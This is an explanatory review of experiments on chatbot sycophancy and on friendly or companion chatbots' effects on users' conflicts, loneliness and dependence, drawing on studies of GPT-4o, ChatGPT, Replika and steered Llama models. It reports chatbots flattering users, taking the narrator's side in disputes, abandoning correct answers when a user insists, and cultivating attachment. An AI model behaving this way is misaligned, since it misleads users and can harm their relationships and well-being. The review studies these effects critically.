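In the live chat, people who had talked to the affirming chatbot rated themselves about 25 percent more in the right. They also scored about 10 percent lower on willingness to repair the relationship, measured by questions about apologising, making things better and changing their own behaviour. Going by the published margins of error, these effects are roughly 0.6 and 0.25 standard deviations. The affirmed group still averaged about 4.4 out of 7 on willingness to repair, so most were still open to making peace.

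The effects were smaller for real quarrels than for imagined ones, as one would expect. People know a good deal about their own disputes and have often made up their minds, whereas someone reading about a stranger's dispute has little information besides the chatbot's reply.

A warm style made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. Participants who thought a person had written the reply trusted it more and rated it higher than those who thought an AI had, but the reply influenced both groups about equally. A cooler tone or an "AI" label would therefore probably not protect users. The replies had a stronger effect on people who considered the adviser objective. In their written comments, participants described the affirming chatbot as objective or unbiased about as often as the disapproving one (7 versus 8 percent).

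Cheng and colleagues suggest that affirming replies affect users partly by keeping their attention on themselves. In the live chats, the affirming chatbot mentioned the other person less often than the disapproving one did. It also raised how that person might see things much less often, in fewer than 10 percent of its replies. Earlier research had found that people who focus on themselves are less inclined to make amends. But the analysis of the chats was exploratory, and the two chatbots differed in many other ways. Testing the explanation would require a chatbot that takes the user's side and also describes the other person's point of view.

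### The missing neutral chatbot

None of the three experiments had a group that talked to a neutral chatbot or to no chatbot. The researchers considered using neutral replies but found that people often read them as approval. The differences in the table could therefore come from the affirming chatbot making people stubborn, the disapproving one making them contrite, or both. Eight rounds of replies that treat your behaviour as morally unacceptable might well make you more apologetic than talking to nobody would.

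It is also unclear whether more apologising was the better outcome in the live experiment. Reddit voters had at least judged the poster to be wrong in the imagined disputes, but nobody had judged the real ones, which the researchers had deliberately chosen to be ambiguous. Some participants in the disapproving group may have become willing to apologise for things that weren't their fault.

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment, with 1,099 people, that did use a neutral comparison. After one conversation about a conflict, people who had used a sycophantic chatbot blamed the other person no more than people who had used a neutral one, and were no worse at taking the other person's perspective. This counts against the idea that sycophantic replies narrow the user's view of the other person.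 The disapproving chatbot may have widened that view instead. The result doesn't contradict the earlier experiments, which measured different things.

### Are Reddit verdicts a fair standard?

Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University questioned the comparison between chatbots and people in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter that Science published in July 2026. Meng argues that popular online comments and experts' replies may not show how people treat each other in real life, where they also flatter each other. Meng adds that a less sycophantic chatbot might seem less empathetic and be less pleasant to use (quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*).

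Cheng and colleagues replied in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* that the right comparison depends on the chatbot's role, and that users often expect it to be an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider at once. They had compared the chatbot with people who had no stake in the dispute because many users want an outside opinion. Their results also held when they compared it with paid online raters. They don't know whether friends would agree more or less than strangers do, since friends have a relationship and a reputation to protect.

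This is a good answer for users who want an impartial view, but it doesn't address a narrower problem with the Reddit figure. The researchers selected posts on which the verdict had gone against the poster, so the human rate of siding with the poster was zero by design. Individual readers presumably disagreed about some of those posts, so a randomly chosen commenter would sometimes have sided with the poster. The models contradicted the verdict 51 percent of the time, but that figure exaggerates how much more agreeable they are than a typical person.

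Another test depends less on knowing the correct verdict. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave a model two versions of each of 1,591 Reddit disputes, one told from the poster's side and one from the opponent's. With no special instructions, GPT-5.4-mini judged both sides blameless in 25 percent of disputes. The rate rose to 63 percent when the researchers told it to put agreement first, and fell to 19 percent when they told it to put accuracy first. Sometimes both people are blameless, so some of these verdicts may be correct. But the disputes were the same each time, so the increase from 19 to 63 percent must reflect the model's tendency to side with whoever is telling the story.

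### Intentions and conduct

In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, the closest measure of behaviour was a message that participants wrote to the other person in an imagined dispute. Of those who had read a disapproving reply, 75 percent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had read an affirming one. The difference is large, and writing an apology takes more effort than ticking a box, but participants did not send the messages and the other person did not exist.

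When participants discussed real quarrels, the researchers asked about their intentions just after the chat and did not check later whether anyone had apologised. The effect on behaviour could be smaller than the effect on intentions, because people calm down and the other person usually gets a chance to respond. It could also last, if the user goes home and restarts the argument. Some Claude users regretted sending messages it had drafted, so a chat can lead to action, but these cases don't show how often that happens.

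### Three weeks of sycophantic advice

In Stanford's (2026) announcement of the Science paper, Cheng worried that people would lose the skills to handle difficult social situations. One conversation can't show whether that happens. A May 2026 paper by Ibrahim and colleagues, including Cheng, reports five studies with 3,075 people in total, including a three-week trial.

Ibrahim and colleagues used GPT-4o in all their studies. Their sycophantic chatbot actively supported the user's views, while the neutral one offered several perspectives without taking sides. Even when told to be neutral, the model still tended to agree with users, so they passed each neutral reply through it a second time to remove any remaining validation. Some studies also included a challenging chatbot, which pointed out flaws in the user's reasoning.

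The first study asked 228 people what they wanted from a conversation about a personal problem. They wanted understanding and reassurance much more from people close to them than from a chatbot, but wanted practical advice about equally from both. In the second study, 391 people discussed a real problem with one of the chatbots. The sycophantic chatbot scored 0.54 standard deviations higher than the neutral one for understanding and 0.73 higher for reassurance, but there was no significant difference in how informative people found them. The sycophantic chatbot's advantage was therefore in the kinds of support that people say they would rather get from those close to them.

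In the third study, 592 people imagined taking the same problem to a friend, relative or partner after the chat. Those who had used the sycophantic chatbot expected to need more effort to make that person understand (0.18 standard deviations). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (0.26 standard deviations). The finding that human company feels "more effortful" is therefore based on what people expected after a single chat. Nobody measured how much effort such a conversation actually took.

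The three-week trial had 1,364 participants, chosen to match the US population in age, gender and ethnicity. The researchers randomly assigned them to the sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about situations where they might be acting unwisely, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Uncritical support could do harm in these situations, so the trial was more likely to find an effect than a trial of everyday use.

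At the end of the study, people in the sycophantic group were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to their chatbot as to friends and family. That preference for people was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group, on a seven-point scale. The sycophantic group's satisfaction with real social interactions averaged 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. They spent about as much time with other people as the neutral group did, and felt no less understood by them.

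Ibrahim and colleagues think the chatbot raised the standard by which users judged other people. People in the neutral group felt more understood by other humans than by the chatbot, with a difference of 0.56 points. In the sycophantic group the difference was 0.13 points, and this narrower gap statistically accounted for 41 percent of the effect on satisfaction. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not assign the gap at random, so something else could have both narrowed the gap and affected satisfaction.

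The drop in satisfaction is the study's most worrying result, but one of its less certain ones. The effect is small, and the researchers had listed satisfaction in advance as an exploratory measure. They measured it in weekly surveys that the group without a chatbot did not complete, so we can't tell whether sycophantic conversations made people less satisfied or neutral ones made them more satisfied. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the sycophantic one didn't make people less intellectually humble or change their general well-being.

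In the last study, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three chatbots, without knowing which was which, and chose one to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot was the choice of 54.6 percent, compared with the third expected by chance. People who picked it tended to say it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say their choice gave the most useful advice. Companies that offer a choice of chatbot personalities therefore can't count on users to pick a less flattering one, although nearly half did.

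### When an agreeable chatbot brings people closer together

Many researchers expect sycophantic advice to push people further in the direction they already lean. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested this in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* with about 1,500 people and 30 standard tasks from economics and related fields, including dividing money with a stranger, choosing investments and estimating a tax bill. Participants said which way they were leaning, then made their final choice either immediately or after chatting with an AI for up to four minutes. Most tasks involved real money.

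The ordinary chatbot imitated consumer products such as ChatGPT, and 62 percent of the arguments it raised supported the user's initial leaning. A second chatbot had extra instructions to help users feel confident in their leaning, which raised the figure to 77 percent.

The researchers compared the final choices of people who had first leaned in opposite directions. Without a chat, these choices were on average 1.03 standard deviations apart. The ordinary chatbot, although sycophantic, reduced this gap by 0.22, while the more sycophantic one reduced it by only 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. The extra sycophancy therefore cancelled the benefit of talking to a chatbot, but it did not push people further apart than if they had decided alone.

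Conlon and Schwardmann also asked people how confident they were that the right choice lay on the side they first favoured. The ordinary chatbot did not significantly change the gap in this confidence between people with opposite leanings. But it made people more confident in their final choices, and more accurate in tasks that had a correct answer.

Few experts expected this result. The researchers described the experiment to 249 specialists in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, and 82 percent predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would make choices diverge. The researchers had drawn attention to sycophancy before asking for the prediction, which may have made the specialists more pessimistic.

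Conlon and Schwardmann think users learn something from the chatbot and allow for its bias. In simplified form, suppose the chatbot's message equals the evidence plus a slant s towards the user's leaning, and the user expects a slant of t. The user subtracts t, which leaves the evidence plus s − t. If the user has judged the slant correctly, only the evidence remains, and two people with opposite leanings move closer together. If the chatbot is more sycophantic than they expect, the leftover slant pushes each of them back towards their own side.

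This would explain why the extra-sycophantic chatbot was less helpful, and why people who used AI at least weekly moved closer together than those who used it less. But regular users differ from others in many ways, and the researchers did not directly measure how much slant people expected.

The results conflict less with those of Cheng and colleagues than they first appear to. In both sets of experiments, people who talked to a more sycophantic chatbot stayed closer to their original position than people who talked to a less sycophantic one. Only Conlon and Schwardmann included a group that did not chat, so only they could show that talking to an ordinary chatbot may still be better than deciding alone.

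That may not hold for quarrels. A chatbot's training can cover how tax brackets work, but its information about someone's sister comes entirely from the user, so it has less independent information to offer and the slant could matter more. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between moral and other tasks, but dividing three dollars with a stranger differs greatly from a family argument. They accept that sycophancy may do more harm where people's identities are involved.

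### Accuracy and approval

Cheng and colleagues argue that companies have little reason to reduce sycophancy because users prefer it, and that training on users' ratings may reinforce it. Conlon and Schwardmann found no demand for more sycophancy. Their participants rated the extra-sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and enjoyable than the ordinary one. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the opening messages from their tasks to 102 other models from 17 companies. All of the models tended to side with the user, but sycophancy had not increased since 2024.

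Naveed and Fain's user studies from November 2026 help explain the difference. They used four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The "objective" version was told to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful, another was told to be mildly sycophantic, and a third strongly sycophantic. The baseline version had no added instructions about its manner.

All four scored 53 or 54 percent on a general knowledge test. The researchers then had a simulated user repeatedly insist on wrong answers to factual questions. The objective version ended with the right answer 82 percent of the time, the baseline 60 percent, the mildly sycophantic version 45 percent and the strongly sycophantic one 9 percent.

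In one study, 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one version of a chatbot. They rated the objective version 3.66 out of 5 for respect and the strongly sycophantic one 4.47. The objective version also scored lower for satisfaction than every other version and lower for trust than the baseline. The two sycophantic versions did no better than the baseline on any of these ratings. People seem to dislike being contradicted, but they give little extra approval to a chatbot that flatters them more than an ordinary one does. That would fit the results of Cheng and colleagues, who compared affirmation with disapproval, and of Conlon and Schwardmann, who compared a sycophantic chatbot with an even more sycophantic one.

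The version made little difference to what people thought or wrote. Participants changed their opinion rating in about 37 percent of discussions, with no significant difference between versions. Their confidence fell in 14 percent of discussions with the objective version and 4 percent with the baseline, although the overall evidence for a difference in confidence was borderline. In a second study, 198 people revised two emails using a chatbot's feedback. Those who used the objective version added more words on average, but their final emails were no better.

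Naveed and Fain call their main result an accuracy-approval gap. But the people who rated the chatbots never saw them answer the factual questions, so the study does not show that anyone preferred wrong answers. The instructions also changed both the chatbot's tone and its willingness to disagree, so users may have disliked the objective version's tone. In the first imagined-quarrel experiment by Cheng and colleagues, a warmer style had little effect on how people rated the replies, which counts somewhat against this explanation.

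## Four weeks of daily ChatGPT use: loneliness and dependence

In 2025, researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI published a four-week trial of how different ways of talking with ChatGPT affect people's loneliness, social life and dependence on the chatbot. The first version of their paper described several effects of voice and conversation topic, but the current version reports no significant effect of either. People who chose to use ChatGPT more fared worse, but the trial can't show that ChatGPT was the cause.

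### How the trial worked

Fang and colleagues recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 completed the study. Those 981 exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT. Participants used special ChatGPT accounts and received $100 for finishing.

The study combined the three modes (text, a neutral voice and an engaging voice) with the three kinds of conversation to make nine groups, averaging 109 people each. Both voice modes used the same model, but the system prompt made the neutral voice more distant and professional than ordinary ChatGPT and the engaging voice more expressive. Some people received a personal prompt each day, such as a request for help reflecting on a treasured memory. Others received a non-personal one, such as a request for help with budgeting, and the rest talked about whatever they liked.

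The trial had four main outcomes.

| Outcome | Questionnaire | Range | First measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | ULS-8 | 1 to 4 | Start of the study |
| Social contact with other people | LSNS-6 | 0 to 5 | Start of the study |
| Emotional dependence on the chatbot | ADS-9 | 1 to 5 | End of week 1 |
| Problematic use of the chatbot | PCUS | 1 to 5 | End of week 1 |

The study first measured dependence and problematic use after a week of chatting, so the recorded changes leave out anything that happened in that week. A bigger concern is that about 61 percent of the recruits did not complete the study. If one version of the chatbot had led the loneliest people to quit, the rest of that group would look less lonely for that reason alone.

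### Expectations about an expressive voice

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, the companion paper to the trial, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI hypothesised that real-time speech would lead to more emotional use than text and affect well-being more. In the questions registered before the trial, however, the team asked only whether an engaging voice would lead to "different levels" of the four outcomes, without predicting a direction.

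Data from ordinary ChatGPT users seemed to support the hypothesis. Phang and colleagues built 25 classifiers, each of which used a language model to answer a question about a conversation, such as whether the chatbot called the user by a pet name. They ran these on 398,707 conversations from October and November 2024. Most detected their emotional cue 3 to 10 times as often in voice conversations as in text.

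This pattern disappeared in the trial, where people could not choose their mode. The engaging voice produced more emotional cues than the neutral one, but its users did not clearly produce more. ChatGPT's text replies contained more of these cues than either voice did. Phang and colleagues infer that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice, which would explain the difference on the platform even if voice itself does not make conversations more emotional.

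OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a joint statement with MIT, reported no worse outcomes with the expressive voice than with the neutral voice or text. But this was a fairly weak test of an appealing chatbot's effects. Nearly 70 percent of participants had never used ChatGPT's voice mode before, the researchers chose the voice for them, and many had to discuss set topics that may have bored them. People in the voice groups could also type. A later trial varied the chatbot's friendliness in measured steps.

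### What changed between the two versions

The March 2025 results were worded more definitely. Among people who used ChatGPT for the same length of time, those who used either voice were less lonely, less dependent and less prone to problematic use than those who used text. These advantages shrank with heavy use, especially for the neutral voice. Personal conversation was associated with slightly more loneliness but less dependence than open-ended conversation. According to the joint statement, non-personal conversations "tended to increase emotional dependence", particularly among heavy users.

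The MIT Media Lab now lists the paper under a new title, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The new title omits the word "Randomized", but the abstract still describes a randomised experiment. According to the abstract, the researchers detected no significant effects of the experimental conditions, although people and chatbots behaved differently across them.

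The new abstract doesn't explain the change, but the original analysis had an obvious weakness. It compared the groups after adjusting for how long people had used ChatGPT, which the assigned mode may itself have affected. Random assignment makes the full groups comparable, but not necessarily the people in each group who used ChatGPT for the same amount of time. Suppose a pleasant voice gets ordinary people to chat for fifteen minutes a day, while only unusually lonely people type for that long. Among people who use ChatGPT for fifteen minutes a day, text will then seem to make people lonely even if it has no effect.

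The number of comparisons may also have mattered. Comparing each voice with text, and each kind of set topic with open-ended conversation, gives 16 comparisons across the four outcomes. If none of these conditions had an effect and the tests were independent, there would be a 56 percent chance of at least one "significant" result. The true figure differs somewhat because outcomes like loneliness and social contact are related. The early paper also tested whether the effects changed with time spent, which made a chance result more likely.

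The early claims that voice protects people, and that personal or non-personal topics affect loneliness and dependence, should therefore be dropped, as should the claim that voice helps light users and harms heavy ones. The engaging voice still shows no sign of harm, but the trial could not rule out a small effect, because with about 327 people in each mode, the margin of error on a difference between two modes is roughly 0.15 standard deviations. The link between heavier use and worse outcomes holds in both versions of the paper and is now its main finding.

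### Why heavy users did worse

Most participants used ChatGPT for little more than the required five minutes a day, or 140 minutes in total, but a few used it far more. When Phang and colleagues divided participants into ten equal groups by time spent, those in the highest groups had less contact with other people at the end than at the start, and had become more dependent and more prone to problematic use. They describe no such trend for loneliness across the ten groups, though a separate analysis found that people who spent more time using ChatGPT were lonelier at the end. The revised paper reports worse outcomes among heavier users regardless of mode or topic.

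The correlation between time spent and change in social contact was modest, at −0.217, where 0 means no linear relationship and −1 means a perfect inverse one. Time spent therefore accounted for about 5 percent of the variation in how people's social contact changed.

One explanation is that isolated people turn to chatbots. Participants who started with less social contact did use ChatGPT slightly more, with a correlation of −0.09. But this can't account for the decline in social contact among heavy users, because people who started with little contact tended to gain some during the month. Phang and colleagues suggest that this gain may be regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually low score to be followed by a more typical one. Whatever the cause, having more of these people among the heavy users should have raised that group's average contact over time.

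A change in someone's life during the month could still explain the pattern. Suppose Daniel's partner leaves him in the second week, too late for a questionnaire on the first day to record it. He stops seeing the friends they shared and spends his evenings talking to ChatGPT. He would finish the trial as a heavy user with a shrinking social life even if the conversations had helped him.

The more worrying explanation is that chatbot use displaces human company. Most participants talked to the chatbot for about five minutes a day, too little to displace much time with people. Displacement is more plausible for the few who used it far more, and a chatbot could also weaken the wish to see people without taking up much time. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, however, people who used a sycophantic chatbot spent about as much time with others as people who used a neutral one.

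Loneliness and chatbot use could also reinforce each other. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026), psychologists surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four English-speaking countries four times over a year. They asked each time how often participants had used chatbots for social purposes such as company or advice on life decisions. Between 26 and 30 percent had done so in each survey, according to *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026).

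People who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more by the next, four months later. Those whose use had increased then tended to report more isolation in the following survey. In an article from the Association for Psychological Science, *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Elizabeth Dunn called the second finding "more surprising and important". It is also less certain, because it came from a single question about isolation, and only the first finding remained when Folk and Dunn used a broader measure of social connection. The broader measure is more stable, so it may have been slower to reflect harm, but the single question may also have captured passing moods.

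Following the same people over time helps to establish what came first, but it doesn't rule out cases like Daniel's. Folk and Dunn asked about major life events, including breakups and moving house, and found that these did not predict more chatbot use later. This is some evidence against the idea that upheaval drives both loneliness and chatbot use, although someone's life can get worse without any event that a survey would list.

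Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes lower well-being among people with small social networks who sought emotional support from AI companions. These people may have sought support because they already felt bad.

Researchers would have to assign the amount of use at random to separate these explanations, such as by asking some people to chat for five minutes a day and others for an hour, or by capping some heavy users' time. The OpenAI and MIT trial set only a minimum amount of use. It does offer indirect evidence, because the most common condition among the top tenth of users was the engaging voice with no set topic. If that combination drew people into longer use, and longer use harmed them, the group assigned to it should have ended up worse off. The trial detected no such effect, but with about 109 people in the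 group, it would probably have missed a small one.

### Emotional use among a small group

OpenAI's analysis of real conversations helps to show who might be at risk. Phang and colleagues ran about 36 million automated classifications on more than 3 million conversations, without anyone at the company reading them. The joint statement's figure of nearly 40 million interactions makes the sample sound larger than it was. The researchers concentrated on heavy users of Advanced Voice Mode, ChatGPT's real-time speech feature. They defined a heavy user as anyone who ranked among the top 1,000 by number of voice messages on any one day.

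Even in this group of about 6,000 people, emotional use was unusual. The typical user triggered most of the classifiers in fewer than 1 percent of conversations, or never. The cues appeared regularly only among the top tenth of users, and for a small number they appeared in more than half of conversations. Over the three months analyzed, emotional use stayed level or declined for most people but rose steadily for a small minority. The researchers could not tell whether ChatGPT or events in those users' lives had caused the increase.

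The team also surveyed heavy users and a random sample of other voice users, and received 4,076 replies. Only a minority in either group considered ChatGPT a friend. Those who did had more conversations in which they expressed affection or sought support, which suggests that the classifiers were detecting something real. But the survey was an optional pop-up on the website, and the voice feature was at first available only on phones, so the replies may not represent voice users well.

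This concentration makes harm hard to detect in an average. If a chatbot made 5 percent of its users lonelier by one standard deviation and had no effect on the rest, average loneliness would rise by 0.05 standard deviations, a third of the margin of error for comparing two modes in the trial. Random assignment can also reduce the number of people harmed in a study, because someone who would seek out an affectionate voice may be assigned text and a prompt about budgeting.

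### A companion chatbot against word games

Unlike the OpenAI and MIT trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) included a group without a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika, a popular companion app, or to play word games such as Wordle, for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. They checked compliance with daily screenshots, and 155 people finished, a much higher completion rate than in the larger trial.

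At the end, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in social health, a score that covers friendships, family relationships and a sense of belonging. They also did not differ in how much they thought the daily task had affected their relationships. But with 78 people in one group and 77 in the other, the margin of error is about 0.3 standard deviations. A change as small as the 0.20 drop in social satisfaction that Ibrahim and colleagues found could easily have gone unnoticed.

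The groups did differ for a while in how much they wanted company. On a scale from 1 to 5, Replika users averaged 1.95 after one week and word-game players 1.46. After two weeks the averages were 1.94 and 1.49, and by day 21 there was no significant difference. Even the higher averages correspond to wanting company only "a little". Guingrich and Graziano interpret the difference as a greater desire to connect with other people, which would be the opposite of displacement. However, the questions were about wanting someone to talk to, support or company "right now", and didn't specify from whom. Some of the Replika users may have wanted more Replika, and the games may have distracted the other group from wanting company.

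The more participants wanted company on the first day, the more likely they were to see Replika as humanlike, for example as conscious or able to feel love. Those who saw it that way reported larger effects on their relationships. They mostly considered these effects helpful, but their social health scores showed no corresponding pattern. Lonelier people were no more likely to see Replika as humanlike, and people with signs of psychological vulnerability reported no larger effects than others did.

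In the OpenAI and MIT trial, by contrast, people who trusted ChatGPT more and found it more socially attractive tended to be more dependent on it. Both results are only correlations, and they are compatible, because a person can feel helped by a chatbot and still come to rely on it too much.

Guingrich and Graziano also mention a five-week experiment by Chandra and colleagues, who told 89 people to use a chatbot for social and emotional conversation and 60 others to carry on as usual. The first group became more attached to the chatbot but not more dependent on it, and they came to like spending time with other people more.

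Four weeks after their own trial, Guingrich and Graziano asked participants whether they had continued their assigned activity. Sixty-five people from each group replied, and 40 of those assigned word games had continued, compared with 14 of those assigned Replika. Replika was clearly no more habit-forming than the word games for people who had been told to use it rather than seeking it out themselves. Only six said they were still using Replika, too few to show what happens to people who become attached.

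## Chatbots made more or less friendly by measured amounts

The OpenAI and MIT trial used written instructions to make one of ChatGPT's voices more engaging than the other, but this gave no exact measure of the difference. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a model's internal activations to set its friendliness at five evenly spaced levels. People at first found the friendlier versions much more engaging, but most of that advantage disappeared over four weeks. During the same period, people grew sadder about parting from the chatbot. The friendliness had no measurable effect on their mental health or social lives.

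Kirk and colleagues varied a quality they call relationship-seeking. A relationship-seeking chatbot acts like a friend. It jokes, simulates emotion, claims to have had its own experiences, gradually reveals more about itself and behaves as if it had a personal stake in the user.

### How a steering vector works

A language model processes text in a series of steps called layers. At each layer, it represents every word or piece of a word as a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. A steering vector is a list of the same length that can be added to or subtracted from the activations at one layer without changing the model's parameters. Adding it shifts everything the model computes afterwards in one direction, and subtracting it shifts the result the opposite way.

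To find a vector for friendliness, the researchers had three language models write thousands of test cases, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply with a distant one. They adjusted the vector until adding it made Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, more likely to give the friendly replies and less likely to give the distant ones.

Suppose that adding the vector doubles the probability of a friendly reply and halves that of a distant one. The natural logarithms of those two ratios are 0.69 and −0.69, a difference of 1.39. Training adjusts the vector to increase this difference. About half the time, at random, the training program subtracts the vector instead and favours the distant reply, so that the same vector can make replies more or less friendly. Kirk and colleagues trained 32 candidate vectors on two sizes of model and chose one, applied at layer 31, that changed friendliness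 strongly without making the replies much less coherent.

A multiplier, λ, sets how much of the vector v is added to the activations a, so the model continues from a + λv. A λ of 1 adds the whole vector, 0.5 adds half of it, 0 leaves the activations unchanged and −1 subtracts the whole vector. In a preliminary study with 297 people, the chatbot's perceived friendliness rose linearly with λ.

The researchers steered the model instead of telling it how friendly to be, because users can persuade a chatbot to abandon such instructions. When simulated users asked for a different manner, such as that of a close friend, models that relied on instructions moved by about four points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model moved by less than a quarter of a point. However, that test used steering multipliers of −1.5 and 1.5, and the trials stayed between −1 and 1, so participants may have found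 the weaker steering easier to override.

The vector also made the model more sycophantic. Its average score on tests of sycophancy rose from 36.9 percent at a λ of −1.5 to 88.6 percent at 1.5. Such side effects are common. *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* (Blas, Jia and Ferrara, 2026) found that steering controls a personality trait fairly predictably but also changes other traits. *The Geometry of Yes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how suppressing directions such as "loving" and "happy" makes a model less sycophantic but harsher. Some of the effects that Kirk and colleagues attribute to friendliness may therefore be responses to the model's agreement with users.

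### Twenty chats or one

For the main trial, the researchers recruited 2,028 British adults, chosen to match the census in age, gender and ethnicity. Participants talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of five multipliers (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1), with about 400 people at each. Half discussed emotional and personal matters, while the rest debated British policies with a chatbot that argued for them. Half of all participants had a chatbot that received summaries of their earlier conversations. Of those who had at least one chat, 91 percent reached the final session.

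Another 1,506 people had a single chat and answered further questions about a month later. The researchers did not randomise who joined which trial, so comparing one chat with twenty gives weaker evidence than comparing doses.

### Liking and wanting

Addiction research distinguishes liking, the pleasure something gives, from wanting, the drive to have more of it. The two usually go together, but a smoker can crave cigarettes without enjoying them much. Kirk and colleagues measured liking by asking participants after every chat how likeable and engaging the chatbot was. They measured wanting mainly by asking participants each Friday how much they agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week".

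The table compares the friendly versions (λ above 0) with the cold ones (λ below 0). All the scales run from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Friendly minus cold, in points |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Sadness at parting | +6.0 |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
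| Seeing the chatbot as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 |
| AI seems conscious | +11.0 |
| AI really is conscious | +4.9 |

The average for engagingness doesn't show that the gap shrank over time. The friendly versions led by 11 points after the first chat but only 4 by the twentieth session. Their ratings fell by 0.17 points per session while those of the cold versions rose by 0.19, so slightly more than half of the narrowing came from the cold versions' rising ratings. Ratings of helpfulness hardly changed.

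Sadness at parting, by contrast, rose by 1.9 points a week on average across all versions, and the gap between the friendliest and coldest versions widened by about 1.2 points a week. People also felt less understood as the weeks passed, especially by the friendlier chatbots. Early excitement also fades in a good friendship, but the friends usually come to understand each other better.

The evidence for the rise in sadness is weaker than the evidence for the fall in liking. The rise came mainly from the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot for good. On earlier Fridays they knew it would be back on Monday, so the same statement referred to a smaller loss. They may have been getting more attached without noticing, or they may have been sorry that the study was over. The evidence that friendliness made the rise steeper was also only just statistically significant.

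Kirk and colleagues therefore also tested behaviour. At the end, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the chatbot or finish immediately. Saying goodbye took time and earned no extra money, but 44 percent did. Those who said goodbye had given sadness ratings averaging 65.6, compared with 35.9 for those who finished immediately, which suggests that the questionnaire measured something real. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after a single chat. But the friendly versions did not receive significantly more goodbyes than the cold ones, because many people also said goodbye to the coldest versions.

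The researchers also looked at how liking and wanting changed in each person. Both rose in 45 percent of participants. In 23 percent, wanting rose while liking fell, which the researchers call a signal of dependency. They estimate that for every 23 people given a friendly chatbot rather than a cold one, one additional person showed this pattern. The figure was one in 11 for a friendly chatbot that discussed emotional topics, compared with a cold one that discussed politics. This method counts only the direction of each trend, so it groups someone whose liking fell slightly and who felt a little sad in the last week with someone who has a serious problem.

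### Moderate friendliness had the strongest effects

The effects peaked at a λ of 0.5, where people found the chatbot most engaging, became most attached to it and most wanted AI companionship in future. These effects were weaker at a λ of 1. Kirk and colleagues compare this drop to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human, and suggest that effusive emotion and claims of a personal past put users off. Participants in the preliminary study had found the replies at a λ of 1 coherent, so garbled text probably doesn't explain the drop. The study tested only five values of λ, so the position of the peak is approximate.

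Commercial chatbots were already close to this peak. The researchers had GPT-4.1 score the replies of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and found that relationship-seeking had risen by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model matched a λ of 0.28. This match is based only on how friendly GPT-4.1 rated the replies, so it is little evidence of how users would feel after a month with each chatbot.

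Companies mostly train models on ratings of single replies or short conversations. A company that compared these chatbots after one session would have found the friendly versions 11 points ahead, nearly three times their lead after twenty sessions. Training on that result would give friendliness more weight than users would give it a month later, and would miss the growing appeal of the colder versions. The friendly versions were still ahead at the end, so the early comparison would have picked the right winner. If the lead had kept shrinking at the same rate, it would have disappeared after about 11 more sessions, but the trial ended before this could be tested.

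### No lasting benefit, and a change in beliefs

People felt slightly better after talking to a friendly chatbot than after talking to a cold one (2.5 points out of 100), but this advantage also shrank. By the end of the month, the friendly versions had made no difference to emotional health, a combined score for well-being, anxiety and depression (0.00 standard deviations, with a margin of error of 0.05). The estimated effect on social health, which covered loneliness and contact with others, was 0.04, with a margin of 0.06. These margins are much narrower than in the ChatGPT and Replika trials, so any average benefit or harm from friendliness is likely to be very small.

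People who spent the month discussing emotional matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with people who had only one chat, the emotional group was no worse off and the political group was slightly better off. Kirk and colleagues conclude that emotional conversations may be a missed opportunity rather than a direct harm, but this conclusion depends on a non-randomised comparison between trials.

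Friendly chatbots also made participants less sure that AI is not conscious, though most still thought it isn't. The single-chat trial found no such effect, and the researchers infer that the change requires repeated exposure. But people in that trial answered a month after their conversation, while the others answered at the end of their last session, so one chat may have had an effect that wore off.

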